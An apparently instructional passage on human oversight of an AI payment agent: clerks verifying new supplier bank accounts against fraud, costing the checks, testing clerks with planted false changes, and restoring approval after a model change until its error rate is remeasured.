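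When the €18,000 invoice arrives, the agent matches it with the order and drafts the payment. The payment system finds that the account is not on the list and sends the clerk a request to add it. The clerk first notes whether this supplier seems likely to have changed banks, then sees both account numbers and phones the supplier. The supplier says it has not changed banks, so the clerk refuses the new account and reports the fraud. The agent then pays the invoice to the old account through the two-hour queue.

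A ten-minute call at €30 an hour costs €5, compared with €3 for the review in the first example. If 9% of such requests are fraudulent, as among the 15 risky payments, and calls expose nine in ten frauds, each call saves about €400 on average. Fifteen calls a day would take two and a half hours, which leaves the clerk time to check the queue.

Two clerks alternate between the requests and other work, and each processes a few invoices by hand every month. The company plants two false account changes a week until it has ten results, then one a month. If the clerks miss most of them, the company first reduces their other requests and improves the screen, because asking them to be more careful would not fix the cause.

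When the company replaces the agent's model, the old error rate no longer applies, so payments above €1,000 should need approval again until the company has measured the new rate. If a clerk catches 60% of errors, each missed error loses €5,000 and each review costs €3, approval costs more than it saves when fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong. To be about 95% sure that the error rate is that low, the company needs 3,000 payments in a row without an error. The agent makes that many in ten days, but the count is reliable only after suppliers have had time to report missing payments.
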